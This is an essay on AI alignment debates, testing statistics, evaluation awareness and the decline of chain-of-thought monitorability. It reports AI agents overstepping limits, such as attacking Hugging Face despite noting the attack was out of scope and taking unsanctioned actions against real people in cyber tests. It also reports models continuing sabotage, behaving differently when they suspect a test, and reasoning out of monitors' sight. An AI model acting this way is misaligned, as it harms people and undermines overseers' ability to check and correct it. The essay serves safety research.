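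In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that work on alignment didn't have to wait for advanced AI. He thought there was a more than 10% chance of what he called prosaic AI, which could do what people do without relying on any new idea about how intelligence works. If he was right about that possibility, researchers already had the kind of system they needed to align. Building a bigger version would teach them about architectures and optimisers, but he didn't expect such details to change the basic problem. Reinforcement learning can train a system to raise any score that a program can calculate, but nobody knew how to turn human wishes into such a score. He thought even strong evidence that nobody could align such systems would be useful, because it would give people a reason to coordinate on building something else.

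His first premise has held up well. The methods used to build Kimi K3 didn't all exist in 2016, since Google published the transformer a year later. But K3 still learns by adjusting weights to reduce an error, and Moonshot didn't need a theory of intelligence to build it.

The second premise is weaker, because a known technique can behave differently in a larger model. Moonshot learned this when its optimiser became unstable, and safety findings can also go out of date this way. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had trouble controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, which was reassuring for anyone who monitors that text. Six months later, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, could control its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Christiano's argument still works if researchers repeat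 their experiments on each new model, but they can't assume that a result from one model will hold for the next.

### The "grown, not designed" argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are much more pessimistic about the same methods. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and so can't trust them to have the intended aims. *Resources for Chapter 2*, on the book's website, contrasts AI systems grown this way with traditional software, which programmers craft by hand.

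Training rewards what a model does, and different aims can lead to the same behaviour during training, much as the three-unit networks A and B did the same task by different procedures. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave an example from evolution. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, but the same taste led people to eat junk food once they had the technology to make it. "You don't get what you train for," he said. On this view, a model that is helpful today may pursue something else when it has more options. Emergent misalignment gives the argument some support, since fine-tuning on insecure code changed models in ways that experts had not foreseen.

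But the argument shows only that training could produce the wrong aims, not how often it does. The bias towards some solutions over others that helps networks generalise might also favour the intended aims, but nobody knows whether it does. Developers can also test a model in thousands of artificial situations and retrain it, whereas nobody was checking the results of evolution for mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody can safely test the most important situation, in which a model has become too powerful for people to correct.

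That reply makes their theory hard to check. Mechanize, an AI company with a stake in the matter, calls it unfalsifiable in an essay reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. I think that criticism is only partly fair.

Researchers can test whether good behaviour breaks down as situations get less like those in training. They can't test beforehand whether a model would turn against people once nobody could stop it. That is a reason to be less confident in the prediction that it would, but also not to put a model in that position to find out.

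### Interpretability before deployment

Amodei accepts the premise that these systems are, in the words of his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, "grown more than they are built". He compares training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, where people set the conditions but not the exact structure, and concludes that people should learn to read that structure. A model's internal computation might show whether it has good aims or merely acts well in tests, which its behaviour alone may not. Because models are improving quickly, he argues that interpretability has to mature before they become very powerful.

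Interpretability may not be ready in time, since researchers have so far explained very little of any frontier model's computation. If it isn't, Amodei's premises support delaying powerful models, which is harder for a company than funding research.

But developers' need for interpretability is growing. According to Axios, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that auditing models for alignment was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as interpretability-based ones.

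### Ordinary technology and responsibility

A fourth group thinks talk of unknowable minds distracts from the people who make and sell the models. Guest and colleagues regard such talk as mystification. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, think people can control it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Companies choose the training data, the safeguards and the release date, so regulators can hold them responsible for those choices without knowing what each weight does.

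An incident in July 2026 supports this view. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did in these tests, and the model was running without the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses for general releases. AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default, which it could do without understanding the model's internal workings.

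Understanding matters more for preventing the next failure. On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok started calling itself MechaHitler. *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, also on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it matters whether the developers told Grok to behave that way or the behaviour grew out of training. The cause affects the remedy, because a developer can quickly delete a bad instruction, whereas behaviour learned in training can be hard to find and remove. The cause may make little difference to legal liability, since many countries hold manufacturers liable for defective products even if they didn't know about the defect.

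Claims to understand the models can serve commercial interests too. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from the same website, describes how the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in a 2023 briefing to the US president, answered advocates of safety guidelines by claiming that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Researchers at leading laboratories who study the insides of models publicly rejected the claim. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes of an intellect "we don't fully understand" and calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination, so admitting ignorance doesn't always go with resisting regulation.

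Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, share the concern about accountability but treat opacity as a real threat to it. They argue that advances in AI's abilities must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. Such scrutiny mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be solving a coding benchmark, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face instead. Axios reports that investigators later found that one agent, in its written reasoning, had called the attack "outside intended scope" and then decided to continue. Without that text, they would have known what the agent did but much less about why.

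### What tests can establish without a mechanism

People often rely on medicines that nobody fully understands. The US Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about how it acts on the brain. Doctors trust it because of trials and long experience.

Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug and none of them has a particular side effect. If the true rate of the side effect is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

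$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

We can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. The same calculation works for 3,000 independent tests of an AI model. For other numbers of tests, the upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of tests.

Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on how much harm the failure would do. One failure in a thousand might be tolerable if it were a clumsy answer, but not if it were an attack on a hospital's computers. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

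The tests also have to be independent. If the 3,000 tests consist of 100 variations on each of 30 scenarios, and the model always responds the same way to all variations of a scenario, they provide no more information than 30 tests, and the limit is about 10%.

Most importantly, the tests have to resemble real use. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957 without properly testing its effects in pregnancy, and it caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 or more children. US regulators approved it for a complication of leprosy in 1998, with strict rules to keep pregnant women from taking it, although researchers didn't identify the protein through which it causes birth defects until 2010. Restrictions can make up for a missing explanation, but only when people know which danger to guard against.

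Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, doubts that tests can establish even this much for a large neural network. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If it gets 120 problems right, he says, we know only that it works for those 120, because we have no theory that covers the rest. This is too strong, because if the 120 are a random sample of the problems people will ask, we can be 95% confident that the program gets less than about 2.5% of such problems wrong. But Worden's objection holds for kinds of problems missing from the sample, and for cases where someone deliberately looks for errors.

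Worden also claims that nobody can ever construct a manageable theory of a large network, since it would have to list billions of weights. The small network that does clock arithmetic shows that a description can be much shorter than a list of weights, although nobody has found such a description for a whole frontier model. Worden's practical proposal, which doesn't depend on this claim, is that developers surround a network with a simpler system that they understand and that can veto its actions. Rails limit a complicated steam locomotive in a similar way, so its engineers needn't consider what it would do off them.

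Developers already combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment present in all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause problems, an analysis of the actual training and an assessment of the models themselves. It argues separately that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. These arguments are stronger together than any one alone, but if models behave unusually well whenever they seem to be under observation, both the experience with earlier models and the new assessment could be misleading. The report lists this among its limitations.

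After the incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 now describes this risk as "low rather than very low". These estimates are judgements and are not based on a calculation like the one for 3,000 trials.

### When the model considers that it may be in a test

Unlike a drug in a trial, a language model might behave differently because it is being tested. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of AISI's test runs on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

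In the worst case, a model's behavior is no evidence of how it would behave in real use whenever the model considers that it might be in a test. If the model considered this in 96% of 3,000 tests, only 120 would count, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 2.5%. The real effect is probably smaller, because a model can consider that it is in a test and still behave as it normally would.

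Anthropic has tried to measure how often evaluation awareness affects a model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judging model looked for internal signs that Mythos 5.2 was treating a situation as a test and that this was shaping a substantive choice. It found these signs in 43% of audit records, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

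A model might behave better in a test because someone is watching, or worse because nobody real can get hurt. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

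Some newer models have behaved better. Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested in this kind of situation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagree about whether the improvement since then comes from better training or awareness of being tested. In other tests, AISI found that two newer Claude models refused to help with safety research much less often than earlier ones. One of them, Mythos Preview, was about twice as likely as Claude Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage, while Opus 4.7 didn't seem to have this problem. AISI says it can't rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the tests.

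These results are still more encouraging than worse behavior would have been. Researchers could check how much of the improvement is real by suppressing a model's internal representation of being tested and repeating the tests, or by measuring how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

### Less visible reasoning

Reasoning models usually work through a problem in writing before answering, producing a text called a chain of thought. People or other models can read this text for signs of intended misbehaviour, which *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called a fragile opportunity for safety. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that reading the chain of thought caught more misbehaviour than looking only at a model's actions, and that most frontier models were "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable".

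The opportunity exists partly because a transformer can perform only a limited number of consecutive steps, one layer after another, before it produces a token. To reason for longer, it has to write something down and read it back. A model that can do more between tokens needs to write less.

Models can now do much more reasoning without writing it out. In AISI's tests, according to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best earlier model solved problems that would take about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* found that, on a broader set of tasks, the model's time horizon without written reasoning was probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that models could pass seven minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes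 by the end of the decade.

Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that OpenAI says it didn't intend this. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and others at OpenAI, suggests a cause. Models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without writing, and some architecture changes improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what it writes. Neither ability is a perfect measure of how easy a model is to monitor, but the researchers conclude that monitoring written reasoning will get harder as models become more intelligent.

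*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that many of the properties UK AISI tracks were weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that alignment is not solved, which makes oversight more important. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

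Developers have some ways to respond. OpenAI now monitors all outside use in which Astra operates tools, which takes significant compute. Korbak and colleagues recommended in 2025 that developers consider how their training decisions affect monitoring. A company can follow that advice fairly easily when choosing between two similar architectures. The advice is much harder to follow when monitoring becomes harder because of better pretraining, since more accurate text prediction is the main reason developers build larger models.
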